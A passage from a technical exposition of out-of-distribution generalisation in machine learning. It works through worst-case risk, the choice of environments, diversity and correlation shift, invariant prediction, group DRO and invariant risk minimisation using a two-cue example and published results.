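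Changing how often each digit appears shows how this set differs from a nuisance-varying family. Suppose that the shape cue causes the label and is +1 in 90% of the inputs instead of half. The label still agrees with shape 75% of the time, whichever value shape takes. But 70% of the labels are now +1, and the shape cue matches about 96% of the positive labels and 25% of the negative ones, compared with 75% of each before. The causal set includes this environment, but the nuisance-varying family excludes it because the family fixes both the label frequencies and the distribution of shape given the label.

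The direction of causation therefore matters, and it isn't always obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss it in a dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that people who annotate photographs derive the label from the pixels, so the image causes the label. The other gives the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy instead. A tumour affects both the X-ray and the biopsy. If we treat the label as the presence of the tumour, the full causal set would permit any change in how tumours look on X-rays, so nothing in the image would reliably predict the label across the set. A nuisance-varying family would be more useful here because it holds the appearance of tumours fixed for each value of the nuisance.

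### Hospitals, cameras and other places

Many datasets record where each example came from, and these places usually differ in several ways at once. For example, the Camelyon17 dataset contains tissue images from five hospitals, which differ in their patients, how they stain the slides and how they capture the images. A change of hospital may therefore alter how the inputs look as well as the correlations between features and labels.

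*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates these two effects. *Diversity shift* occurs when some feature values appear in only one of two environments, for example when one hospital uses a stain that the other does not. *Correlation shift* occurs when the same feature values appear in both environments but relate differently to the label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the label's distribution given the input does not.

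To measure the two shifts, Ye and colleagues compare a training distribution $p$ with a test distribution $q$. They consider only features $z$ that do not determine the label, and sort their values into a set $\mathcal{S}$ that occurs in one environment only and a set $\mathcal{T}$ that occurs in both. They then define

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

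Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the influence of feature values that are rare in either environment. The definitions assume equal label frequencies, and reweighting the examples can make them equal.

In the two-cue problem, both colours occur half the time in every environment, so the diversity shift is zero. The integral for correlation shift becomes a sum equal to the difference between the two values of $p$. The correlation shift is 0.10 between the training environments, and 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test environment.

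If every example in the test environment were blue, a colour absent from training, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0. The training data would then not determine what a colour rule should predict for blue examples. Ye and colleagues made a similar change to ColoredMNIST by adding blue to the test digits, and estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of 0.00.

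For real images nobody has a list of the relevant features. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell which environment an example came from, given its input and label, and estimate both shifts from the network's internal features. Their estimates include the following:

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
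| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | Relation of colour to the label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Relation of gender to hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Relation of setting to the label | 0.11 | 0.24 |

These numbers are rough. The Camelyon17 estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80. The zeros in the last column also need care, because correlation shift counts only feature values that occur in both environments. Terra Incognita, which contains camera-trap photographs from the collection of Beery and colleagues, has a diversity shift of 0.92, which leaves few such values to compare. Its zero therefore does not establish that backgrounds relate to species in the same way at every site. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions imply a trade-off between diversity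 shift and correlation shift.

How a dataset is labelled usually depends on the kind of shift it contains. According to *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), datasets with diversity shift include a domain label for each example. Datasets with correlation shift often include labels for the attributes that could cause spurious correlations, or are split into partitions where the correlations differ in strength.

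Researchers often create the partitions themselves. The version of NICO in the table consists of real photographs of animals and vehicles, which Ye and colleagues sorted so that the setting would predict the label. One training environment has 400 animals in forests and 10 on snow, with the numbers reversed for vehicles. In the test environment, 90 animals are on snow and 10 in forests.

Environments taken as found are real, but they may not include the changes that matter later. If five hospitals all use chest tubes in the same way, their data don't show what happens at a sixth that uses them differently. Inputs unlike any seen in training are a further problem, because, as a student in Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue remarks, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on them without prior knowledge.

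### How regrouping changes the solution

The choice between these descriptions can change the optimally robust classifier even for the same data. Suppose the data come in equal amounts from the two training environments of the two-cue problem, with $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.8. If we treat these two sources as the environments, the optimally robust classifier is the colour-only rule, as before.

We can also divide the same examples, regardless of source, into four groups by label and colour. The two groups where colour matches the label each contain 42.5% of the pooled examples, and the other two each contain 7.5%. The shape cue still matches the label 75% of the time within every group.

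Reweighting these groups can produce any value of $p$ from 0 to 1. Each group where colour matches the label gets a weight of $p/2$, and each of the others gets $(1-p)/2$. Weights of 5% and 45% reproduce the test environment, where $p = 0.1$. Neither training source had a reversed correlation, but the few examples where colour didn't match the label are enough to construct one.

The colour-only rule is always right in two of the groups and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-case error is now 1. The shape-only rule has an error of 0.25 in every group. No classifier has a lower worst-case error, because equal weights on the four groups give $p$ = 0.5, where the lowest possible error is 0.25. The shape-only rule is therefore optimally robust over the groups. ERM still chooses the colour-only rule, because the pooled data have not changed.

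#### A side effect on label frequencies

Mixtures of the four groups can also change how common each label is. If groups with the label +1 get 90% of the weight, an example whose shape cue is −1 has a 75% chance of being labelled +1, compared with 25% in the original data. Under the definition used here, even shape is not a stable feature over this set, because only the distribution of shape given the label stays the same, while the probability of the label given shape changes with the label frequencies.

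This makes no difference to the solution in the two-cue problem, because shape is equally reliable for both labels. If it were not, the wider set could change the answer. Suppose shape is right for 90% of positive examples and 60% of negative ones. With equally common labels, following shape gives an error of 0.25, and no classifier has a lower worst-case error when only the relation between colour and label can vary.

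If the environments include all mixtures of the groups, however, following shape has a worst-case error of 0.40, which occurs when all the labels are negative. A randomised classifier does better by predicting −1 about 23% of the time when the shape cue is +1, and always when it is −1. Its error is about 0.31 for both labels. If a developer was sure that the labels would stay balanced, using this classifier would raise the error from 0.25 to about 0.31 to protect against a shift that the developer had ruled out.

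In the two-cue problem, we can avoid this by dividing the pooled data into two environments, one where colour matches the label and one where it does not. Both have balanced labels, and their mixtures still cover every $p$ from 0 to 1.

### Is the choice of environments circular?

Nothing in the calculation required us to group by colour. Other ways of dividing the same pooled data lead to different solutions:

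| Environments | Optimally robust rule | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sources | Colour only | 0.20 |
| Groups by label and colour | Shape only | 0.25 |
| Groups by label and shape | Colour only | 0.15 |
| Groups by label, colour and shape | A coin toss | 0.50 |

Grouping by label and shape treats shape as the cue that may change. The shape-only rule is then always wrong in two of the groups, while the colour-only rule is right 85% of the time in all four. Grouping by both cues leaves neither reliable across the groups, because every combination of shape and colour appears in one group with the label +1 and in another with −1. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly warn that splitting a dataset by arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance of interest.

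This dependence leads to the objection that worst-case training is meant to remove spurious features, but only someone who already knows which features are spurious can choose the right groups. The method then seems to assume what it was meant to discover. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call this a "fundamental paradox". They propose to find the environments by learning a distribution over transformations of the data, but someone still has to choose the range of transformations.

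The objection applies most directly to groups and nuisance-varying families, because someone must name the attribute or nuisance to define them. It is weaker when the environments are hospitals or cameras, because a dataset can record where an image came from without anyone knowing which of its features are spurious. But recording the source may not be enough, since in the two-cue problem the original sources are known and the optimally robust classifier over them still relies on colour.

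Some outside knowledge is unavoidable. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm there is a nuisance-varying family in which some predictor is right 90% of the time in every environment, but the algorithm, trained on inputs and labels from one of these environments, is right no more than half the time in another. Their proof uses two families that share an environment, so data from that environment do not identify the relevant family. No classifier beats chance in every environment of both families.

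Suppose that shape and colour each match the label 90% of the time in the training data, independently given the label. In one family of environments, only the reliability of colour varies, and in another, only the reliability of shape varies. A classifier that follows shape is right 90% of the time in every environment of the first family, but almost always wrong in some environments of the second. The reverse is true of a classifier that follows colour. The training data are the same in both cases, so a developer needs some other reason to trust one cue over the other.

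The objection is therefore right that we cannot learn from the environments which features are spurious if we had to know that to choose them. But choosing them is still useful, because it makes explicit what the developer expects to change in deployment, which makes that expectation easier to challenge. ERM also assumes something about deployment, that it will resemble the pooled training data, but developers can easily use ERM without saying so. For example, if a developer groups chest X-rays by diagnosis and chest tube, the mixtures include a clinic where only patients without a collapsed lung have tubes. A radiologist can say whether any real clinic comes close to that, and the developer can narrow the set if none does.

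## When does minimising worst-case risk make a classifier ignore spurious features?

An optimally robust classifier ignores a spurious feature if, in some environment or mixture of environments, the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. Variation in the feature's relation to the label is not enough. If the feature predicts the label in the same direction in every environment, a classifier can usually lower its worst-case risk by using it, though it would rely on it less than a classifier trained by ERM. The two-cue example shows this most clearly under a loss that depends on confidence, because slight reliance on colour can leave the zero-one loss unchanged.

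### The two-cue example under log loss

The logarithmic loss, or log loss, is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Always answering 50% gives a log loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, so a classifier with a higher loss does worse than one that ignores its input.

It is convenient to write predictions as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so their evidence adds up. If $s$ and $c$ are the values of the two cues, the best predictor in the environment with parameter $p$ has log-odds

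$$s\,\ln 3 + c\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The shape cue has a weight of $\ln 3$ because it is right three times as often as it is wrong. The second coefficient is the weight on colour.

The optimally robust predictor over the training pair, $p$ = 0.8 and $p$ = 0.9, gives colour a weight of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the best weight for $p$ = 0.8. Its loss is 0.415 at $p$ = 0.8, where no predictor can do better, and 0.308 at $p$ = 0.9, where colour is right more often. Its worst-case loss is therefore 0.415, the lowest possible.

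In the test environment, $p$ = 0.1, the same predictor has a loss of 1.169. ERM on the pooled data gives colour a weight of 1.73 and has a test loss of 1.381. The best shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.562 in every environment. Minimising worst-case risk over the training pair therefore lowers the test loss relative to ERM, but leaves it more than twice that of the shape-only predictor.

The same argument applies to any range of $p$ that stays above 0.5, and the lowest value in the range always determines the weight on colour:

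| Range of $p$ | Weight on colour | Worst log loss in the range | Log loss at $p$ = 0.1 | Optimal rule under zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.9 | $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ | 0.415 | 1.169 | Colour only |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | $\ln \tfrac73 \approx 0.85$ | 0.500 | 0.887 | Shape only |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ | 0.547 | 0.700 | Shape only |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | Shape only |
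| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | Shape only |

The two losses disagree in the second and third rows. For the range from 0.6 to 0.9, the log-loss predictor gives shape a larger weight than colour, so it always favours the label that shape indicates, and its error rate is 25% in every environment. Colour affects only its confidence, which is 82% when the cues agree and 67% when they disagree. In the test environment the cues agree in 30% of cases, and when they do, shape is right only a quarter of the time, but the predictor is still 82% confident. Its loss is 0.700, slightly worse than if it had given each label a probability of 50%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the predictor ignored colour.

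### Why variation alone is not enough

Colour is spurious over the range from 0.8 to 0.9 because the strength of its relation to the label changes, though the direction stays the same. In every environment and every mixture of environments, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time, so a predictor that treats it as 80% reliable never overestimates its reliability. Ignoring colour would raise the worst-case loss from 0.415 to 0.562, so a classifier that minimises worst-case risk still uses it.

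Adding the test environment makes the mixture with $p$ = 0.5 possible again. In that mixture, colour carries no information and no predictor has a log loss below 0.562. The shape-only predictor has exactly that loss in every environment, and any weight on colour would raise the loss in the mixture, so the shape-only predictor is the unique solution.

This argument works for other problems and other losses. Let $f_s$ be the best predictor that uses only stable features, and suppose that some mixture $Q$ of the environments meets two conditions:

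- In $Q$, someone who knows the stable features learns nothing more about the label from the spurious ones.
- The risk of $f_s$ in $Q$ equals its worst-case risk.

Then for any classifier $f$,

$$\max_e R_e(f)\ \ge\ R_Q(f)\ \ge\ R_Q(f_s)\ =\ \max_e R_e(f_s)$$

The first step holds because a mixture's risk is an average, the second holds because $f_s$ is the best possible predictor in $Q$, and the last step is exactly the second condition. So $f_s$ is optimally robust.

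Where the minimax theorem applies, it gives a converse for log loss. The optimally robust predictor is also the best predictor for the least favourable mixture, so it reports the label's true probabilities in that mixture. It can ignore colour only if colour makes no difference to those probabilities once shape is known. Under zero-one loss, it is enough that colour never changes which label is more likely. In the two-cue problem this happens as soon as $p$ falls below 0.75, when colour is still informative.

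### Interventions in a linear model

The theorems on this subject mostly differ in how they guarantee a suitable environment. Arjovsky and colleagues do it by allowing interventions of any size. Their regression example, which came up earlier because its worst-case error can be infinite, has three equations:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Each $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with the given mean and variance. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. Regressing on both variables gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, which change with the environment. In the two training environments, the coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91 (for $\sigma^2 = 10$) and 0.95 (for $\sigma^2 = 20$).

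Over the full set of environments, $X_2$ can be arbitrarily large, so any linear predictor $\alpha_1X_1+\alpha_2X_2$ with $\alpha_2 \neq 0$ has unbounded worst-case risk. $X_1$ can also be arbitrarily large, so $\alpha_1$ must be 1. This leaves only $\hat Y = X_1$, whose risk is the variance of the noise in $Y$, which is bounded.

Over the two training environments alone, the solution is almost the reverse. A linear predictor's squared error never falls as $\sigma^2$ grows, so minimising worst-case risk means minimising risk in the environment with $\sigma^2$ = 20. The best predictor there gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.95 and has a risk of 0.95, compared with 20 for the stable predictor.

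Huge interventions shorten the proof, but a single ordinary environment would be enough. Both conditions from the general argument hold if, in one environment, $X_2$ is replaced with noise unrelated to $Y$ and the noise in $Y$ is at its maximum allowed level. This environment corresponds to $p$ = 0.5 in the two-cue problem.

#### Bounded shifts

Shifts that move $X_2$ without breaking its link to $Y$ have a weaker effect. Suppose $\sigma^2$ stays at 20 and an environment may add any constant between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to $X_2$. Adding $d$ raises the squared error by $\alpha_2^2d^2$, so the worst shift has size $\delta$. Minimising the resulting error over linear predictors gives

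$$\alpha_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1+\delta^2}, \qquad \alpha_1 = 1-\alpha_2$$

The weight on $X_2$ falls from 0.95 with no shift to 0.17 when $\delta$ = 10 and 0.002 when $\delta$ = 100, but it never reaches zero. An equal mixture of the shifts $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ only adds noise to $X_2$, which still carries a little information about $Y$. A developer who expects a hospital's scanner to drift by a limited amount should therefore put less weight on the scanner reading, but minimising worst-case risk gives no reason to discard it.

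### When only the stable relation has to hold

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a more general result. They assume some subset of the input features has the same relation to the target in every training environment and in the test environment. Their main theorem also assumes this relation is linear, with noise that is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment. The set of environments contains every distribution that preserves the relation, apart from a technical restriction on densities. A linear regression on the stable features alone minimises the worst-case squared error over this set. They also prove a nonlinear version.

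Toyota and Fukumizu use essentially the same proof for general functions. It has four steps:

1. Take any predictor $f$ and any environment $a$ in the set.
2. Construct an environment $b$ that keeps the joint distribution of the stable features and the label from $a$, but draws the other features independently of both. This environment preserves the stable relation, so it is in the set.
3. In $b$ the other features are pure noise, so the risk of $f$ is at least that of $f_s$.
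4. The predictor $f_s$ has the same risk in $a$ and $b$, because it uses only the stable features. The worst-case risk of $f$ is therefore at least the risk of $f_s$ in $a$.

Since $a$ could be any environment, $f$ cannot have a lower worst-case risk than $f_s$. The proof depends on step 2. If chest tubes are at least somewhat informative about collapsed lungs in every real hospital, and the set contains only real hospitals, environment $b$ may not belong to the set.

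The assumption about the test environment is also strong. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that no one can test it using training data, and they doubt that anyone could prove anything useful about domain generalisation without a similar assumption.

The result shows that $f_s$ is one solution, but others may use spurious features. Suppose the shape cue is right for 75% of blurred photographs and 95% of sharp ones, and environments may differ in how many photographs are blurred and in how colour relates to the label. The shape-only rule has its worst error, 25%, when every photograph is blurred. A second classifier follows colour on a random fifth of the sharp photographs and shape on the rest. Even if colour is always wrong, this classifier's error on sharp photographs is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. Its worst-case error is still 25%, so it is optimally robust too. This cannot happen in the linear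 theorem, because it assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

#### The link to causes

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues connect their assumption to causal models by noting that the target's direct causes form a stable set if environments arise from interventions that don't change the target's own equation. Arjovsky and colleagues state a stronger link for their very broad set of environments, where a predictor is invariant exactly when it minimises out-of-distribution risk, and exactly when it predicts from the direct causes alone.

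This equivalence depends on how broad the set of environments is. In their regression example, always predicting zero is also invariant across the two training environments. Only an environment that shifts $X_1$, and with it the mean of $Y$, rules it out.

Over a narrower set of environments, effects of the label can also be stable predictors, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allow their best-predicting stable set of features to include direct effects of the label. An optimally robust classifier therefore relies only on causes of the label if the environments disturb everything else that predicts it.

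### When does invariant risk minimisation give the same answer?

A developer would normally have to find the stable features first, and IRM is a method for doing so. Among the representations that are invariant over the training environments, it chooses one that allows the lowest total training risk. Toyota and Fukumizu ask whether the resulting predictor minimises out-of-distribution risk. They call a representation invariant if the label's whole distribution given the representation is the same in every environment, and they again consider all environments that preserve the stable relation. For the squared loss, they prove that every solution of IRM is optimally robust under four conditions:

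- Every continuous representation that is invariant over the training environments is invariant over all environments.
- Between them, the training environments cover all possible values of the stable features.
- The representation has more dimensions than the stable features.
- The density of the target given the stable features is continuous.

For log loss, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must be possible for every value of the stable features.

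The proof combines the four-step argument above with a second result, that no representation can be invariant over all these environments if it depends on spurious features. Suppose a representation changes with the background for some animal shape that could belong to either of two species. In one environment, animals with that shape always stand on grass if they belong to the first species and on sand if they belong to the second. In another environment, the backgrounds are swapped. The representation of this shape on grass then always corresponds to the first species in one environment and never does in the other, so the representation is not invariant.

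This construction works only if shape leaves some doubt about the species, which is why log loss needs the extra condition. The two-cue problem meets that condition because shape is wrong a quarter of the time. The cows and camels example does not meet it if shape determines the species. In that case the theorem gives no guarantee, even though a classifier that recognised shapes perfectly would be robust.

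The first condition is the hardest to meet because it assumes that the training environments already expose every unstable representation. Toyota and Fukumizu knew of no general way to ensure this in their setting. They also assume that the IRM problem can be solved exactly, which practical versions of IRM do not do. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which even an exact solution does not minimise out-of-distribution risk.

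### Randomising the nuisance

Another way to reach an environment where the spurious feature carries no information is to construct it. Puli and colleagues do this for nuisance-varying families, in which only the relation between the nuisance and the label changes. They define the *nuisance-randomised distribution* as

$$p_{\perp}(x,y,z) = p(y)\,p_{tr}(z)\,p(x\mid y,z)$$

where $p_{tr}(z)$ is the distribution of the nuisance in the training data. A cow then has the same chance of standing on snow as a penguin. In the two-cue problem this is the environment with $p$ = 0.5. The proposed predictor reports the label's probabilities given the input under this distribution, written $p_{\perp}(y\mid x)$.

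Randomising the nuisance is not always enough. In their example where the nuisance cancels in the sum $x_1+x_2$, $x_1$ is noisier than $x_2$, so the best predictor under the nuisance-randomised distribution gives $x_2$ more weight and the nuisance no longer cancels. A large enough change in the relation between nuisance and label can then make this predictor worse than one that uses no input.

To exclude such cases, Puli and colleagues require that, under the nuisance-randomised distribution, the nuisance give no further information about the label once the input is known. In every environment of the family, their predictor is then at least as good as predicting from the label frequencies alone. If the full input does not meet the requirement, they look for a representation of it that does, such as $x_1+x_2$.

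An appendix to their paper goes further and presents the nuisance-randomised predictor as minimax optimal. The proposition assumes that the family contains the nuisance-randomised distribution. It also assumes that the relation between nuisance and label varies enough that, for any environment where the two are dependent, the best predictor for that environment does worse in some other environment in the family than predicting from the label frequencies alone. The nuisance-randomised predictor never does worse than the label frequencies, so it seems to have the lowest worst-case risk.

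The proposition compares only predictors that are optimal for some environment in the family, so it does not cover all classifiers. It measures performance by the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an environment's true label probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence is the amount by which the log loss exceeds the lowest achievable in that environment, so the criterion is a form of regret rather than risk.

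That choice causes a problem. The proof compares each predictor with the label frequencies, which is enough to establish the result for worst-case log loss. It does not establish it for the KL divergence, because the lowest achievable loss differs between environments. The two-cue problem provides a counterexample if the family consists of $p$ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99, which meets all the assumptions:

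| Predictor | Largest log loss | Largest expected KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only (optimal for $p$ = 0.5) | 0.562 | 0.512 |
| Optimal for $p$ = 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.423 |

The shape-only predictor has a lower worst-case log loss than the predictor that puts some weight on colour. It does worse under the KL criterion because it ignores colour, which is a very reliable cue at $p$ = 0.99. The predictor that uses colour recovers part of that loss but does worse at $p$ = 0.1. Environments varied enough to eliminate a spurious feature under one criterion may therefore not eliminate it under another.

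### When the stable features carry little information

The weaker the stable features are, the more useful a spurious feature becomes. Suppose the shape cue is right only 55% of the time and $p$ ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. Under zero-one loss, the colour-only rule has a worst-case error of 0.40 and the shape-only rule has an error of 0.45. The optimally robust rule now follows colour, whereas it followed shape over the same range when shape was right 75% of the time. Under log loss, the weight on colour is $\ln 1.5$ in both cases because it depends only on colour's lowest reliability.

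If the range of $p$ includes 0.5, the log-loss solution ignores colour no matter how weak the shape cue is. When the shape cue is right 55% of the time, the solution's loss is 0.688, barely below the 0.693 from assigning each label a probability of 50%. When the shape cue carries no information, the solution assigns those 50% probabilities to every input. It is then optimally robust and ignores every spurious feature, but it is useless as a classifier.

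Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found a similar pattern for average rather than worst-case error. In their model, the unstable feature equals the target times a coefficient $\gamma$, plus noise, and each environment draws its own $\gamma$ at random. If $\gamma$ averages zero, regression on the stable features alone has an average error no higher than that of regression on all features of the pooled data. If $\gamma$ has a non-zero average, this is guaranteed only if $\gamma$ varies enough between environments. When it varies little, the unstable feature's correlation with the target usually has the same sign, and the pooled regression on all features can have the lower average error.

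### Which stable features should the classifier use?

Using all the stable features seems natural when there are several, and Puli and colleagues prove a result of this kind for representations that meet their requirement on the nuisance. If one such representation captures everything about the label that the others do, it is at least as good as they are in every environment of the family. In their example, an animal's whole outline would be at least as good as the presence of horns alone.

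*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that using all the stable information can raise the worst-case risk. In its causal model, some variables, called *mutable*, respond to their causes differently in different environments, while the target and the remaining, stable variables keep the same mechanisms. The paper's predictors treat each mutable variable as if someone had set its value by intervention, so the value gives no information about its causes. Each predictor also uses some subset of the stable variables, and the aim is to find the subset with the lowest worst-case squared error.

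A small medical example with the same causal structure as their counterexample shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 80% of patients have a disease. A test is positive for 75% of the ill patients who take it and never for healthy ones. Hospitals differ in whom they test, so testing is the mutable variable, while the test result is stable given the disease and the decision to test. Untested patients simply have no positive result. If hospitals tested people regardless of illness, the correct probabilities of disease would be:

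- 100% after a positive result
- 50% after a negative result
- 80% for an untested patient

A predictor that uses the test result predicts these figures. A predictor that ignores the result always predicts 80%, with a mean squared error of 0.16 in every hospital. If a hospital tests a random half of its patients, using the result lowers the error to 0.13.

Now suppose a hospital tests exactly the patients who are ill. The untested patients are all healthy, but the predictor still gives them an 80% chance of disease. A quarter of the ill patients test negative, and the predictor gives them only a 50% chance. The predictor's error is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.178, which is worse than the 0.16 from ignoring the test result.

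The four-step proof does not rule this out, because it concerns ordinary conditional probabilities given stable features. Here the decision to test affects how to read the result, so the predictor cannot simply discard that decision. According to Liu and colleagues, using every stable variable is optimal if, in the causal graph, the target has no direct effect on any variable downstream of one of its mutable direct effects. The medical example violates this condition, because the disease directly affects both the decision to test and the result that follows from it.

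When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each subset by searching for the most damaging way to set the mutable variables given their causes, and then choose the subset with the lowest estimate. For the predictor that uses the test result, the most damaging policy is to test all the ill patients and no others.

Their search covers only predictors of this form, and a predictor of a different form does better in the medical example. It predicts 100% after a positive result and 80% in every other case. Its worst-case error is again 0.16, and its error is lower than the constant predictor's in any hospital that tests at least some of its ill patients.

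## Can the classifier be learned from the environments available in training?

Data from a few environments determine the optimally robust classifier only if some further assumption connects those environments to the rest of the set. The main methods differ in that assumption. Group DRO assumes that every environment is a mixture of groups in the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that whatever is stable across the training environments is stable across all the others. Risk extrapolation assumes that new environments differ in the same directions as the training environments, but by more. All three methods must also learn from finite samples, using neural networks large enough to memorise them.

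### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the largest average training loss over a list of groups:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \hat R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\hat R_g$ for the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. The developer has to label every training example with its group, such as "waterbird on land".

One could train by finding the worst group at each step and updating the network on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable under some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually:

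1. Draw an example from a group $g$ and compute its loss.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ for that example, scaled by $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.2 and 0.2, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After ten updates for each group, the harder group's weight rises from 50% to 73%. In practice its loss would fall as the network trained more on it, and the weights would settle. This is the same game between learner and adversary, played in small steps. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof does not cover neural networks. On them, the algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary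 training.

### Why group DRO needed regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on their bird photographs (Waterbirds), the celebrity portraits (CelebA) and the sentence pairs (MultiNLI). They used standard networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
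| To convergence, standard settings | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Stopped early | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The first two rows show why the objective alone was not enough. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so it nearly minimises both the average and the maximum training loss across groups. The test results were poor because the networks generalised better on some groups than on others. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO trained to convergence was no better than ERM, or only slightly better. On Waterbirds it was 17 points better, even though both networks had fitted the training set perfectly, so two networks with perfect training accuracy can still differ on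 new data.

The remedy was to penalise large weights more heavily, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. The usual penalty adds 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and Sagawa and colleagues raised the factor to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network then had to make some training errors, and the training objective determined which groups they fell in. With ERM, they fell in the rare group. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7%, which matches 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Getting the other 36 wrong lowers average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst training group. Average test accuracy was about the same for both methods, at 95.7% for ERM and 96.6% for group DRO.

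With the strong penalty, the text network's results were similar or worse, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI to 77.7%. Preventing a perfect fit seems to matter more than the method used to prevent it.

Small groups still generalised worse than large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

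A simpler method gave much of the benefit on images. Sampling every group equally often, with the other settings tuned, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal weights are only a guess at the least favourable mixture. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

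### Why a maximum over the training environments is not enough

Group DRO can remove a spurious feature if the groups break its relation to the label. Its objective does not favour removing colour when the environments are the two original sources of the two-cue problem, because the colour-only rule is optimally robust over that pair. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) tested this on ColoredMNIST in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Minimising the larger of the two training risks gave 22.3% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM.

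Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted such a failure, because minimising the maximum risk only reweights the training environments. They argue that this lets a predictor interpolate between those environments, whereas invariance lets it extrapolate beyond them. In their regression example, robust learning works for noise levels between the two seen in training, while a predictor that has found the invariant relation works for all noise levels.

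### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM splits the classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

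where $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. The constraint requires that no training environment could lower its own risk by replacing $w$. In the two-cue problem with log loss, any representation that keeps colour fails this test. Keeping only shape and discarding everything both pass, and IRM selects shape because its risk is lower.

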